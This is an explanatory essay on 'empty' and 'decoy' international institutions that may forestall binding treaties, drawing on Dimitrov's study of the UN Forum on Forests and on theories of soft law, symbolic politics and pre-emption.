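# Decoy and Empty International Institutions That Forestall Binding Treaties

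## What an empty or decoy institution is

An empty institution is an international body or standing agreement whose founding text gives it no power to make or carry out policy. It may still have members, a secretariat, yearly sessions and an impressive name. A decoy institution is an empty institution that at least some of its founders intend to deflect demands for binding rules. Both terms come from the study of environmental diplomacy, chiefly the work of Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada. He began attending United Nations environmental negotiations in 1999 and took on a formal role in the European Union's climate delegation in 2009.

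Governments sometimes create permanent international bodies that have no rules and no power to write any. After repeated talks on deforestation failed, they set up the United Nations Forum on Forests, which *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005) called "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". This is puzzling because such a body takes money and time to run and, on paper, does nothing for the states that wanted a treaty. Governments that cannot agree on a treaty could instead stop talking, or compromise on weak rules, as most people would expect diplomats to do.

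In the same article, Dimitrov wrote that states sometimes design decoy institutions "whose function is to preempt governance". In 2019 he defined the wider category, empty institutions, as lasting sets of rules and meetings whose mandates exclude making or carrying out policy. He also speaks of "hollow" agreements, and said in an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021) that he uses the two terms as synonyms. Anyone can check the 2019 definition against a document because it includes no motive, whereas "decoy" implies a purpose, which is much harder to check.

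### Treaties, declarations, mandates and consensus

A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on rights and duties under international law. States also call such agreements conventions, protocols, covenants or charters. The title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. An agreement's legal status depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations.

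Treaties are made in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds no one. Each government then decides whether to accept the duties in it, usually by ratification, a formal act that often needs parliament's approval. The treaty typically enters into force some time after a fixed number of states have ratified it, and it then applies only to states that consented, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). This can take years. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the rules for treaties, is dated 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

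A treaty can be binding without penalties for violations. Most environmental treaties have none, Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast, and strong sanctions are also very rare in treaties on security, human rights and political economy. A country that broke the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, faced only larger obligations in the next period, which he called a very hypothetical burden. Yet most states comply with most of the environmental treaties they join, which he counts among the puzzles of his field. A lack of penalties therefore cannot be what makes an institution empty, because nearly every treaty would then count as empty.

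A declaration usually announces aims without creating duties. It may carry what the Department of Justice Canada calls political or moral force, but states do not ratify it. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is an example. The title can mislead here too, because the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. Lawyers call voluntary texts "soft law". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards in this category.

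The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, is trying to define non-legally binding international agreements. In June 2026 its drafting committee proposed a working definition: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, explained in his statement *Non-legally binding international agreements* that the words "as such" mean the agreement itself creates no legal duty, though it can still have legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

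Fife also reported that the project concerns documents that contain commitments. This matters for the argument about decoys because a non-binding text need not be empty. It can contain policy, such as a commitment to cut a named pollutant by a stated amount before a stated year, even though a government that ignores it breaks no law. A binding framework convention, on the other hand, may contain little beyond general objectives until a later protocol adds specific obligations. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol.

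A mandate is the founding text that sets out what a body may do. It may allow the body to adopt rules, spend money or inspect facilities, or it may limit the body to discussion. Emptiness depends on the mandate, so the details of a few paragraphs can determine whether an institution counts as empty.

By default, a conference that meets to write a treaty can adopt the text by a vote of two thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Many environmental talks instead run on consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Dimitrov described one such objection on The Ecopolitics Podcast. At a 2007 meeting on a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments commission assessments of climate science, Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supply. A day and a half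 of separate negotiation failed to move the Saudi delegation, and the map was left out. But other states can sometimes override an objection, as they did at Cancún in 2010 when they accepted a set of climate agreements that Bolivia had tried to block.

When states decide by consensus, a single opponent can block a treaty, but the treaty's supporters can also block whatever body takes its place. If an empty institution was created by consensus, states that wanted much more could have blocked it but chose not to. Its founders may have had quite different aims, which is why the definition of a decoy refers to "at least some" of them.

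### Empty is different from ineffective

Poor results do not make an institution "empty", though the two are easily confused. The Cairo Review (2023) applied the word to the yearly UN climate conferences, citing Dimitrov's idea of agreements that lack substantial, binding commitments, and then said that the conferences have failed to prevent dangerous warming. They may well have failed at that, but they produced the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which both impose obligations on governments.

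Dimitrov himself concluded in the podcast interview that the Paris Agreement is not clearly an empty institution, because it obliges governments to formulate a climate policy and revise it every five years to make it more ambitious, and because many of the negotiators seriously wanted strong policy.

An institution is empty if its founders gave it no powers. An institution with powers may still fail because it lacks money or competent staff, or because its members ignore its decisions, but this can happen even when the founders wanted it to work. An institution without powers has no policy to get wrong. If "empty" covered both kinds, it would just mean "disappointing", and the founding text would not show whether an institution was empty.

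### Three claims that need different evidence

Accusations of decoy-building usually combine three claims: that a body is empty, that someone meant it to deflect demands for binding rules, and that it delayed a treaty or made one less likely. Dimitrov made all three on the podcast. He said that hollow agreements look like policy agreements, but states deliberately design them to deliver no policy and use them to hide failed negotiations. Without them, he said, the public and campaign groups would see the failure and keep pushing. He may be right about all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

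Emptiness is the easiest feature to establish, because it depends on whether the mandate gives the institution any power to adopt rules, or to oversee or fund their application. Vague wording can make this hard to judge, and a later amendment can give powers to an institution that began with none, so every version of the mandate has to be checked. Still, people who disagree on other questions about these institutions should be able to agree on what a mandate permits.

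Showing that an institution is a decoy takes more evidence than showing that it is empty, because a decoy must be intended to head off a treaty. Governments negotiate mandates closely, so a missing power is rarely an oversight, but a state can want a body to have no powers for other reasons. It may think the subject needs only discussion, or fear a costly bureaucracy. The best evidence of intent to head off a treaty is an internal memorandum or an instruction to delegates that states it, followed by remarks made during the talks. Conduct is weaker evidence. A government might oppose the treaty, propose the substitute body and then strike powers from its draft mandate because it sincerely believes in voluntary cooperation.

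Such evidence is scarce because the public record is thinnest for the parts of a negotiation where a motive would show. Dimitrov said in the interview that accredited civil society observers can watch the opening and closing of a UN negotiation, but that organisers keep them out of many of the working groups where delegates settle the text. No observer sees the private consultations between two delegations.

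Forestalling is the hardest claim to prove because it depends on what would have happened had the institution not been created. Showing that a body was created and no treaty followed is not enough. In the typical case the talks had already collapsed, and whatever made them collapse may have continued to block a treaty with or without the body. Evidence for comparison could come from a similar problem on which states created nothing (scholars call a problem without any international policy agreement a non-regime), or from experiments on whether voluntary measures reduce people's support for binding ones. Records of governments citing the existing body when they refuse new talks are also useful, but they prove only that a government offered the excuse, since it might have refused anyway.

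In practice, one of these claims can also be true without the others. A decoy can fail to prevent a treaty. A forum founded in good faith can delay one by occupying the few diplomats who work on the subject. Even an institution with real obligations can serve as cover. Dimitrov thinks countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use the Paris Agreement to excuse weak policies at home. Some critics predict weak results without claiming that anyone intended them. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that year's AI Impact Summit, a large international gathering on artificial intelligence, would fall short of a meaningful governance agreement because it had too many agendas.

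### Four readings of a weak body

Even when a body has a clear mandate and can do nothing but talk, people who know the case well may disagree about its purpose.

Those who regard these institutions as decoys argue that they relieve public pressure on governments. When talks produce nothing, the failure is visible and campaigners can target it, but if the talks produce a forum, a government can point to it as something that already exists. On this view, the forum only has to exist to have this effect, and its meetings hardly matter.

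Others think governments created the forum to save face. On this account, the treaty had already failed before anyone proposed the forum, so the forum prevented nothing, and governments simply did not want to end the talks without a result. Much of this reading comes from Dimitrov himself. He argued that a "norm of environmental multilateralism", a shared expectation that states deal with environmental problems together, forbids states to abandon failed initiatives, and that this helps to explain both why they created the forest forum and why every state takes part in it. In the same article, he also describes decoys that preempt governance. The two accounts are compatible if some governments wanted to avoid embarrassment and others wanted to prevent a treaty, or if a forum created to save face later reduced the pressure for a treaty. They conflict over whether a treaty was still achievable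 when the forum was created.

A more hopeful reading treats the weak body as a non-binding first step that later leads to binding rules. Its proponents say that states rarely accept strong institutions all at once, and that they need time to build trust and work out the details. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument about the most capable AI systems. It takes the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models but does not expect governments to create equivalents immediately, so it recommends incremental steps that build on existing work. Diplomacy has a form for provisional agreements, the *modus vivendi*, which the parties intend to replace with something more permanent and detailed.

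Some non-binding texts have later become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not originally binding, but according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, its provisions later became binding as customary law, the law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Such examples reveal little about how often this happens, because people rarely write about the declarations that never became binding.

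On the remaining reading, a forum can have value even if no treaty ever comes, because it can spread information, bring officials into regular contact and slowly shift ideas of what a responsible government does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a version of this view among people who think AI treaties infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate through existing voluntary initiatives. The IPCC is probably the best example in its favour. It assesses science and makes no policy, so the short definition, read literally, would count it as empty. Yet Saudi Arabia spent a day and a half obstructing one of its maps, and governments do not usually fight that hard over information that has no effect.

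Dimitrov argues that even a talking shop can do harm, because hollow institutions feed scepticism about whether global governance can work at all. That harm would fall on other negotiations and be very hard to measure.

More than one of these readings can be true of the same body, because delegations may back it for different reasons. An opponent of the treaty may propose a forum to get rid of the issue, while a supporter accepts it as a first step toward a treaty and a third delegation, tired of negotiating, wants something to announce on the last day.

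## Why governments would create a body that cannot act

Governments that create a powerless body presumably get something in return for its cost. Dimitrov offers three hypotheses: the body lets them block policy, hide failed talks, or avoid the consequences of walking out. Scholars of domestic politics, regulation and elections have described similar behaviour, some of them with formal models. Under an opposing theory, mostly from international law, governments choose weak arrangements for respectable reasons.

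### Blocking policy, hiding failure and staying at the table

According to the hypothesis that these bodies block policy, some governments oppose a treaty that others demand but expect criticism if they refuse outright. They therefore propose or accept a permanent body and make sure its mandate gives it no powers. When the demand returns a few years later, they can answer, as Dimitrov put it on the Ecopolitics Podcast, "We don't need anything else." Treaty supporters must then explain why the existing body is inadequate, which is harder to argue publicly than that nothing exists. Meanwhile, inaction looks legitimate because governments are visibly "dealing with" the problem.

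Creating an empty body to forestall a treaty only works if the treaty's opponents expect the pressure to continue (otherwise they could just wait), and if the people applying the pressure accept the body as an answer. The hypothesis also needs to explain why the treaty's supporters agreed to the body when they could have vetoed it under a consensus rule. Perhaps they hoped that it would grow, or had no better option. A government that finds a forum useful as an excuse after ten years may not have planned to use it that way at the start.

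Under the hypothesis that empty institutions hide failure, the main audience is at home and the benefit comes quickly. When years of talks reach their closing date without a treaty, ministers can still show journalists a new permanent body with a name and a date for its first session, which from a distance looks much like success. Treaty supporters benefit at least as much as opponents because they had promised a treaty, which would explain why they agree to the body. The body comes too late to stop that treaty, but it could delay the next attempt if an obvious failure would have led to an outcry and a new round of talks.

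Under Dimitrov's norm of environmental multilateralism, a government that leaves negotiations alone attracts far more blame than one that stays and concedes nothing, so every government stays. They still disagree about policy, because the norm has not changed what any of them wants, but they can all accept an arrangement that keeps them in the talks and commits them to nothing. Since the norm puts pressure on governments to take part but has little effect on what they agree to, it can produce a body with full membership and an empty mandate, even if nobody intends to deceive.

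These hypotheses lead to different predictions. If treaty opponents want to block policy, they should be the ones who propose the body and strike powers from the draft, while they still fear a treaty. If governments want to hide a failure, the proposal should appear late, from any side, and interest should fade once press coverage ends. The norm would explain why states with almost no stake in the subject join and keep attending for years. All of these can happen in one negotiation, which makes the hypotheses hard to tell apart.

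### Symbolic politics

The idea that a public measure can calm people without doing much for them is older than the study of environmental treaties. The American political scientist Murray Edelman developed it in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which is mostly about domestic government. He noticed that well-publicised regulatory laws, such as the American antitrust statutes, often delivered less than they promised, yet the public rarely protested.

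Edelman argued that politics gives organised groups and the general public different kinds of benefit. Small organised groups, such as the firms in a regulated industry, want tangible things like money, licences and exemptions, and watch closely to see whether they get them. The unorganised public is vaguely worried and has no means of following the details. A law with a reassuring name eases that worry. People conclude that someone has taken charge and stop pressing for action, which Edelman called quiescence. The organised groups then shape how officials apply the law.

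Reassurance explains why anyone would accept a powerless body as an answer, which the blocking hypothesis alone does not. Few people read the mandate of an international forum. Professional campaigners do, and they probably know within a day that it gives the forum no power. But their supporters are reassured and stop donating and writing to ministers, so the campaigners lose their audience even though their own opinion hasn't changed. If this is right, decoys should work best on subjects that are frightening, technical and remote from daily life, and badly where many people can check the results for themselves.

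Edelman's theory does not assume that legislators are cynical. A weak law quiets the public just as much when a sincere reformer settles for it as when an opponent designs it to be weak. The theory is therefore better evidence for the effect of a decoy than for the intention behind it.

### Sham standards

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, attributes weak international rules to the interests of the largest economies. In an essay about his book *All Politics Is Global* for Cato Unbound (2007), he argued that a concert of great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of any issue. He used "great powers" to mean governments with large domestic markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. Firms everywhere adopt the standards of those markets because they want to sell there, and smaller states follow.

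Whether the great powers agree depends largely on what it would cost each of them to change its own rules. Travellers would benefit from a single electrical plug, but rewiring whole countries would cost more than that benefit is worth, so an agreement on plugs could not leave everyone better off. Drezner's book predicts different outcomes depending on whether the great powers agree and whether smaller states share their preferences. If the great powers agree and other states do too, common standards follow. If the great powers agree but other states resist, they set the rules in a small club and press the others to comply, as the G7 countries did on money laundering. If the great powers disagree but each has followers, two rival sets of standards compete. If they disagree and smaller states side with neither, Drezner expects "sham standards".

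The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), described sham standards as apparent rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. According to Drezner, governments sign them so they can claim that international coordination exists. His example was the regulation of internet content, where he predicted that each country would block what it disliked and that any global standard would be a sham. He later added China to the list of great powers, which made him even more pessimistic.

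A sham standard differs slightly from an empty institution because it at least has the form of a rule, while an empty institution may have no rules at all. Drezner argues that disagreement among the great powers prevents effective rules and that the sham standard is only a result, so removing it would change nothing. Dimitrov's blocking hypothesis, by contrast, assumes that without the empty institution there would be more pressure for a treaty and some chance of getting one. Drezner's conditions are therefore a useful check on any accusation of forestalling, because a decoy had little left to prevent if the largest powers' interests were incompatible from the beginning.

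### Models of pre-emption

Economists have studied a similar manoeuvre by firms. The usual starting point is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), on why companies would clean up more than the law requires. Its model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise, which is hard because they have to find each other, raise money and learn the subject. If they do organise, they compete with the firms to influence the government's regulation.

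A firm that understands this will look for the smallest voluntary cut that keeps consumers from organising. This resembles a company keeping a competitor out of its market, except that a company normally deters a rival by making entry less profitable, while here the firms deter political "entry" by making consumers better off. Once consumers already have most of what they want, the remainder is not worth a campaign.

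In this model, pre-emption does consumers no harm. They could still organise after the firms made their cuts, and would be in at least as good a position as before. So if they choose not to organise, they must prefer what they have. This depends on the cuts being real and on consumers knowing what they are worth. Consistent with the model, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals as membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, rose. That is good evidence that threats produce voluntary action, though not that the voluntary action prevented a law. The firms also reduced their emissions, whereas members of an empty forum need not do anything.

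Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added a regulator and let events unfold over time. "Private politics" is their term for campaigns that target companies directly instead of lobbying legislators. The firm can adopt permanent self-regulation at any moment. An activist can start a boycott, which is costly to run, and later call it off. The government can regulate. Each player watches the others and may gain by waiting for another to move first.

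Without an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and the possibility of private campaigns helps activists and harms the firm. With an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to head off public regulation, and the possibility of private campaigns instead harms activists and helps the firm. One reason is that a regulator who would otherwise have acted may hold off in the hope that the firm will give way, and the firm gains from the wait. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but brings delay.

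Competition also affects whether a boycott works. In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, a plain-language summary, Egorov and Harstad (2018) compared Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell, which wanted to sink an obsolete oil storage tank in the Atlantic, with the long boycott of Nestlé over infant formula. Drivers could easily buy petrol elsewhere, and sales at Shell's German stations fell by 40 percent at one point. Nestlé had a dominant market position and held out for more than a decade, until regulators in many jurisdictions intervened. Most governments are in at least as strong a position as Nestlé, since campaigners abroad cannot switch to another state the way customers switch to another company.

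The analogy with treaties is imperfect. No world regulator exists, and the nearest equivalent is a treaty conference with a real chance of success. A firm can regulate itself without others' consent, while treaty opponents need the supporters' consent to set up an international body. In both models, firms restrain themselves in response to a threat of regulation or a boycott. Governments that create a body after treaty talks collapse no longer face an immediate threat of binding rules. The models therefore fit such cases only if the governments fear that the talks will resume or that the public will punish them for the failure.

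### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when a substitute body helps the public and when it harms it. Suppose a campaign for a treaty costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.5, and the treaty would be worth 100 to the public. Without a substitute body, the campaign's average benefit is 0.5 × 100 = 50, or 20 after subtracting its cost, so it goes ahead.

Now suppose governments create a voluntary body that people believe is worth 45 and that will remain if the campaign fails. Success would replace it with something worth 100, an improvement of 55. Campaigning therefore has an expected gain of 0.5 × 55 = 27.5, which is less than the 30 it requires, so the campaign stops.

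If the body is worth 45, as in the case Maxwell and colleagues modelled, the public is better off, because it would otherwise have expected 20. If the body is worth nothing, the public has lost that expected 20. The campaigners reason the same way in both cases, so their decision to stop is not evidence of the body's value.

With these numbers, a body stops the campaign if people believe it is worth more than 40, and the public is better off if it is actually worth more than 20. People could therefore overrate a body considerably and still benefit from it. A decoy does harm only if people overrate it by a lot and keep doing so. A forum that meets every year and never decides anything should eventually lose its reputation, and once people think it is worth less than 40, the campaign becomes worthwhile again. A decoy therefore seems more likely to delay a treaty than to prevent it permanently,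 unless the campaign's organisations have dissolved in the meantime.

Much of the argument about decoys depends on how well informed the people who want a treaty are. If they judge institutions accurately, only a valuable substitute will deter them, but a worthless one can be enough if they respond to names and ceremonies, as Edelman thought. Experiments address part of this question. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that modest voluntary programmes by firms made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation.

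### Weak treaties and re-election

Governments also consider elections. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) start from what they call the "Paradox of Weak Agreements", which is that democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements even though negotiating is slow and expensive and most of the agreements lack effective monitoring or enforcement. Canada, for example, ratified the Kyoto Protocol and later reneged on it.

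In the basic model, a home country pollutes and a foreign country suffers. The two governments can sign a treaty that requires the home country to clean up or face a sanction. The home country then holds an election between a green party, which finds compliance relatively cheap, and a brown party, which finds it expensive, with the median voter in between. The winner decides whether to comply. The model assumes that the governments can make side payments to each other, that the foreign country will certainly impose the agreed sanction, and that nobody in the home country would clean up without a treaty.

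Suppose the green party puts the cost of compliance at 2, the median voter at 5 and the brown party at 8. Both parties would comply under a sanction of 10 (a strong treaty), and neither would under a sanction of 1 (an ineffective one). Either way, the parties behave identically after the election, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one of them. A sanction between 2 and 8 makes the treaty weak, meaning that compliance depends on who wins.

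A green government that wants to stay in office will set the sanction at 8, just low enough that the brown party would refuse to comply. The voter loses 5 if the government complies and 8 if it is sanctioned, so the green party has an advantage of 3. A brown government will set the sanction at 2. The voter would then lose 5 under the green party, which would comply, but only 2 under the brown party, which would accept the sanction, so the brown party has an advantage of 3. Both parties therefore prefer a weak treaty, although they want different sanctions.

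Battaglini and Harstad proved that if holding office is valuable enough, the two countries in their model always sign a treaty, and it is always weak. This is true even when a strong treaty, or no treaty, would be best for the foreign country and the median voter combined. Without electoral ambition, governments in the model never do better with a weak treaty. When governments can choose how much pollution to cut, they also commit to larger cuts than they would without elections.

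In an extension of the model, the government can also invest in green technology, which makes compliance cheaper. If reputational penalties for non-compliance rise, a government that benefits from a weak treaty can invest less, so that compliance still depends on the election. Stronger penalties, such as harsher public criticism of laggards in agreements that rely on it, would then have no effect on compliance unless they were large enough to make the government give up on a weak treaty.

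In the *Journal of Political Economy*, Battaglini and Harstad (2020) presented their argument as one about international treaties in general. They reported that preliminary evidence from forty years of environmental treaties fits their predictions.

This result applies only partly to empty institutions. A weak treaty in the model contains a real obligation, which one party would honour. An empty institution imposes no obligations, so both parties would treat it in the same way and it would give neither an advantage. The voters in the model are also fully informed, so it cannot include a decoy in Dimitrov's sense. The model does show that a government can gain from an agreement that it does not expect every successor to honour, without being hostile to the treaty's aims. But this gain depends on an electorate that votes partly on the treaty, which must be rare for a subject like forest policy.

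### The case for soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) is the classic account of why sensible governments with honest intentions would choose weak arrangements. It describes international law by how binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it delegates to a third party such as a court or agency. Law becomes "softer" as any of these weakens. This usage is broader than the common one, because a binding but very vague treaty also counts as soft.

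In their account, hard law makes promises credible and reduces later disputes over what those promises mean. But to adopt it, states need lawyers to examine every clause and parliaments to approve the text, and they may have to give an outside body control over a sensitive subject. Governments that expect these difficulties bargain harder and may not sign. A softer agreement can take effect while negotiators of a hard one would still be arguing over definitions.

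The argument for voluntary targets is stronger when nobody knows how large a problem is or what a remedy will cost, because a binding rule may commit states to the wrong thing for decades. With a voluntary target, they can try a policy, compare results and correct the target at the next meeting. States that distrust each other can also find out at low risk whether the others keep their word. Abbott and Snidal thought that soft law sometimes leads to harder law but is often preferable in its own right. An arrangement that never becomes a treaty has therefore not necessarily failed.

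People who hold this view have a good reply to the charge that a voluntary body is a decoy. If states would have vetoed a treaty anyway, the fair comparison is between the voluntary body and no body at all.

But Abbott and Snidal describe states trading one dimension against another. A state that dislikes binding duties can accept precise voluntary targets, and a state that fears precision can accept a general duty. An empty institution is at or near the bottom on all three dimensions. The wish to avoid burdens does not alone explain this, since having no institution would burden states even less. Learning might explain it if the body gathers information that someone can use to revise policy. The evidence that soft commitments change behaviour is also more uneven than their popularity suggests. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) observed in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* that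 many scholars credit ambitious goals with little legal force for policy changes in human rights and development, but that few have tested such goals in environmental agreements.

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, objected that much of this literature treats cooperation as a problem everyone wants to solve, when states often disagree about who should gain and who should bear the burdens. They argued that soft and hard law tend to complement each other when such conflict is mild, especially among powerful states, with guidelines filling gaps in a treaty or laying the groundwork for one. When powerful states are in serious conflict, they use one kind of law to undercut the other. A state that dislikes a binding rule promotes a voluntary text elsewhere that takes a different approach, then cites that text when the rule is being interpreted.

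Their main example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that writes food standards, had long produced voluntary guidance. World Trade Organization rules then gave its standards legal weight in trade disputes, which made this soft law harder in effect. Delegates began to fight over Codex texts as if they were negotiating a treaty. The forum had been useful partly because little depended on it, and discussion there became much more difficult. The example supports the decoy theory only by analogy, because binding rules already existed in this case, whereas a decoy is supposed to prevent them.

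The worked example can cover both outcomes, because a forum may change a campaign's chance of success as well as its reward. Suppose that officials learn enough in the forum to raise the chance of a treaty from 0.5 to 0.6. If the public believes the body is worth 45, a treaty would add 55, so campaigning has an expected gain of 0.6 × 55 = 33. This exceeds the cost of 30, and the campaign continues. Even if the body turns out to be worthless, the public can expect 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, compared with 20 if there were no forum. But if treaty opponents use the sessions to write vague principles that they later cite against stricter wording, the chance might fall to 0.4. The campaign would then be worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 to the public, half its value without the forum, even if nobody mistook the forum for a solution.

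## Observation from inside the talks: forests after Rio

Dimitrov's main example of governments creating a body that cannot act comes from the forest negotiations that followed the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The negotiations lasted most of a decade and ended without a treaty. The case is unusually well documented, partly because Dimitrov attended some of the talks.

### Twenty-one rounds of talks

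Dimitrov's study draws on 21 negotiating rounds that he attended over ten years and on interviews with 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries. He attended some meetings as a member of a delegation and others as an official reporter. He used the same method to study other talks, including those that led to the Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

Such access is valuable because UN documents mostly record what states agreed in the end. The fullest public account of the forest talks comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers attend UN environmental meetings and publish summaries. But its *4th Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests (IFF-4)* (2000) explains that the Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on informal consultations or on contact groups, the small meetings that work on disputed wording, because these are confidential. A reader therefore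 learns that "one developed country" wanted square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around every mention of the new forum, but not which country it was. Someone in the room would know, and could ask the delegate about it afterwards.

The same closeness can distort what a researcher sees. A delegate hears his own side's reasoning directly and the other side's mostly as rumour, so he may more readily suspect opponents of bad faith. Dimitrov had a formal role with the European Union, most of whose members wanted a forest treaty, but only in climate talks and only from 2009. Diplomats interviewed after a failure have reasons to blame others or to claim that they never expected much. Nobody else can check what was said in a private conversation twenty years ago.

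The Bulletin is a useful but not fully independent check on Dimitrov's account, because he wrote one of its issues with Baldwin, Davenport and other colleagues. The governments of the United States and Canada were among its main donors, but they led opposite camps on the forest treaty, so it is hard to guess which way their money would have biased the reporting, if at all.

### From Rio to a permanent forum

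The idea of a binding forest convention apparently came from Ola Ullsten, a former Swedish prime minister who was reviewing an international plan for tropical forests. According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, the plan's failure to limit forest destruction had appalled him. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) soon took up the idea, reportedly because it felt left out of the other environmental treaties then under negotiation. In 1990 the United States became the first state to propose a convention, as Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, pointed out. (UNCED is the official abbreviation for the Rio summit.)

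The Rio summit did not produce a binding forest treaty. According to Humphreys, a scholar of forest politics, Northern governments treated forests as a global environmental concern, while Southern governments cared mainly about their own environmental and development problems. The International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO) later recalled that ministers at Rio instead worked through the night to settle the disputed passages of a voluntary text. The text's official title begins "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles", and diplomats call it the Forest Principles.

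In 1995 the UN Commission on Sustainable Development set up an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests to continue the discussion. The panel met four times and finished in February 1997 with about 140 proposals for action. It could not agree on money, trade, or whether to start negotiating a convention, so it forwarded a list of options. That June the UN General Assembly replaced it with an Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, whose tasks included working towards consensus on international arrangements, "for example, a legally-binding instrument". The forum held its first session on 1–3 October 1997 (Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, 1997) and its fourth in New York from 31 January to 11 February 2000 (final report, Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, 2000).

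By that last session both camps were well established. Canada led the treaty supporters and wanted a negotiating committee to start work. Russia, most of the EU, Switzerland and a number of smaller states were on its side. The United States, which had proposed a convention ten years earlier, now led the opponents with Brazil. India, Australia and New Zealand also argued against a treaty or for something non-binding. The split was not the usual one between rich and poor countries. Malaysia, which many accounts blame for the failure at Rio, spoke in favour of a treaty in 2000.

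In Dimitrov's account, the United States proposed the permanent forum. At the session, it called for a non-binding arrangement under the Commission on Sustainable Development. But many other governments also wanted something permanent. Zambia, speaking for African environment ministers, preferred a new permanent forum to a treaty without reliable funding. The G-77/China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked for a permanent dialogue, and the EU wanted a permanent arrangement, preferably with a treaty.

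The co-chairs' first draft, on 4 February, proposed a UN Forest Council with a steering committee and a small secretariat, but left out the treaty. Some countries disliked the word "Council". Three days later, the draft contained both a UN Forum on Forests and a committee to negotiate a treaty. Supporters and opponents of a treaty each tried to remove the half they disliked.

The final plenary opened at midnight on 11 February. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fourth Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000) gives a timeline of what followed. Canada wanted the text to refer to developing a legal framework. The G-77/China objected to the word "develop" and complained that the draft contained no financial commitments. At 2:15 am Bagher Asadi of Iran, one of the co-chairs, asked key delegates to settle the matter in a side room, where a handful of delegations argued for about two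 and a half hours. Most of the others sat in the conference hall and listened to rumours of deadlock. At 5:11 am the Canadians came out and announced that everyone was satisfied with the paragraph. The meeting closed at 6:50 am.

### The "Monty Python paragraph"

The paragraph they agreed on is nicknamed the "Monty Python paragraph", after the British comedy group. It required the new forum, within five years, to "consider with a view to recommending the parameters of a mandate". The purpose of that mandate would be "developing a legal framework" for "all types of forests".

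The forum only had to "consider" these parameters. The framework might be a treaty, though negotiators avoided the words "convention" and "legally binding instrument", but it could also be some arrangement of existing treaties. "All types" meant that the rules would cover northern forests as well as tropical ones. The mandate would be the instruction to start negotiating the framework, and its parameters would be an outline of that instruction. The forum could not adopt even the outline. It could only recommend it to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which would pass it to the General Assembly. The words "with a view to" made this recommendation a purpose of the discussion, not a required result.

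Each phrase therefore added a step between the forum and a treaty. The forum could have discussed the subject after four years, recommended nothing and still complied with the wording. The final resolution also made this discussion depend on an assessment of progress, which gave anyone who wanted a delay another point to dispute.

The Canadian delegation nevertheless told the closing session that it was proud to have achieved what Canada had wanted for so long. Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged the wording "sufficiently obscure" for both camps to feel successful, and quoted a delegate who expected lawyers to spend large amounts of public money working out what the negotiators had meant. Canada had some reason to be pleased, though it may just have been making the best of a defeat. The first draft had not mentioned a treaty, while the final text put the question on the agenda with a date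 and included the word "develop", though only after a long run of qualifications.

### What the founding resolution allowed

ECOSOC created the UN Forum on Forests on 18 October 2000 through Resolution 2000/35, titled *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000). Dimitrov considered only one of its clauses substantive. Under that clause, paragraph 4(f), the forum is to "seek ways and means of strengthening synergies and coordination" when others make and carry out forest policy, for instance by sharing its session reports with other bodies.

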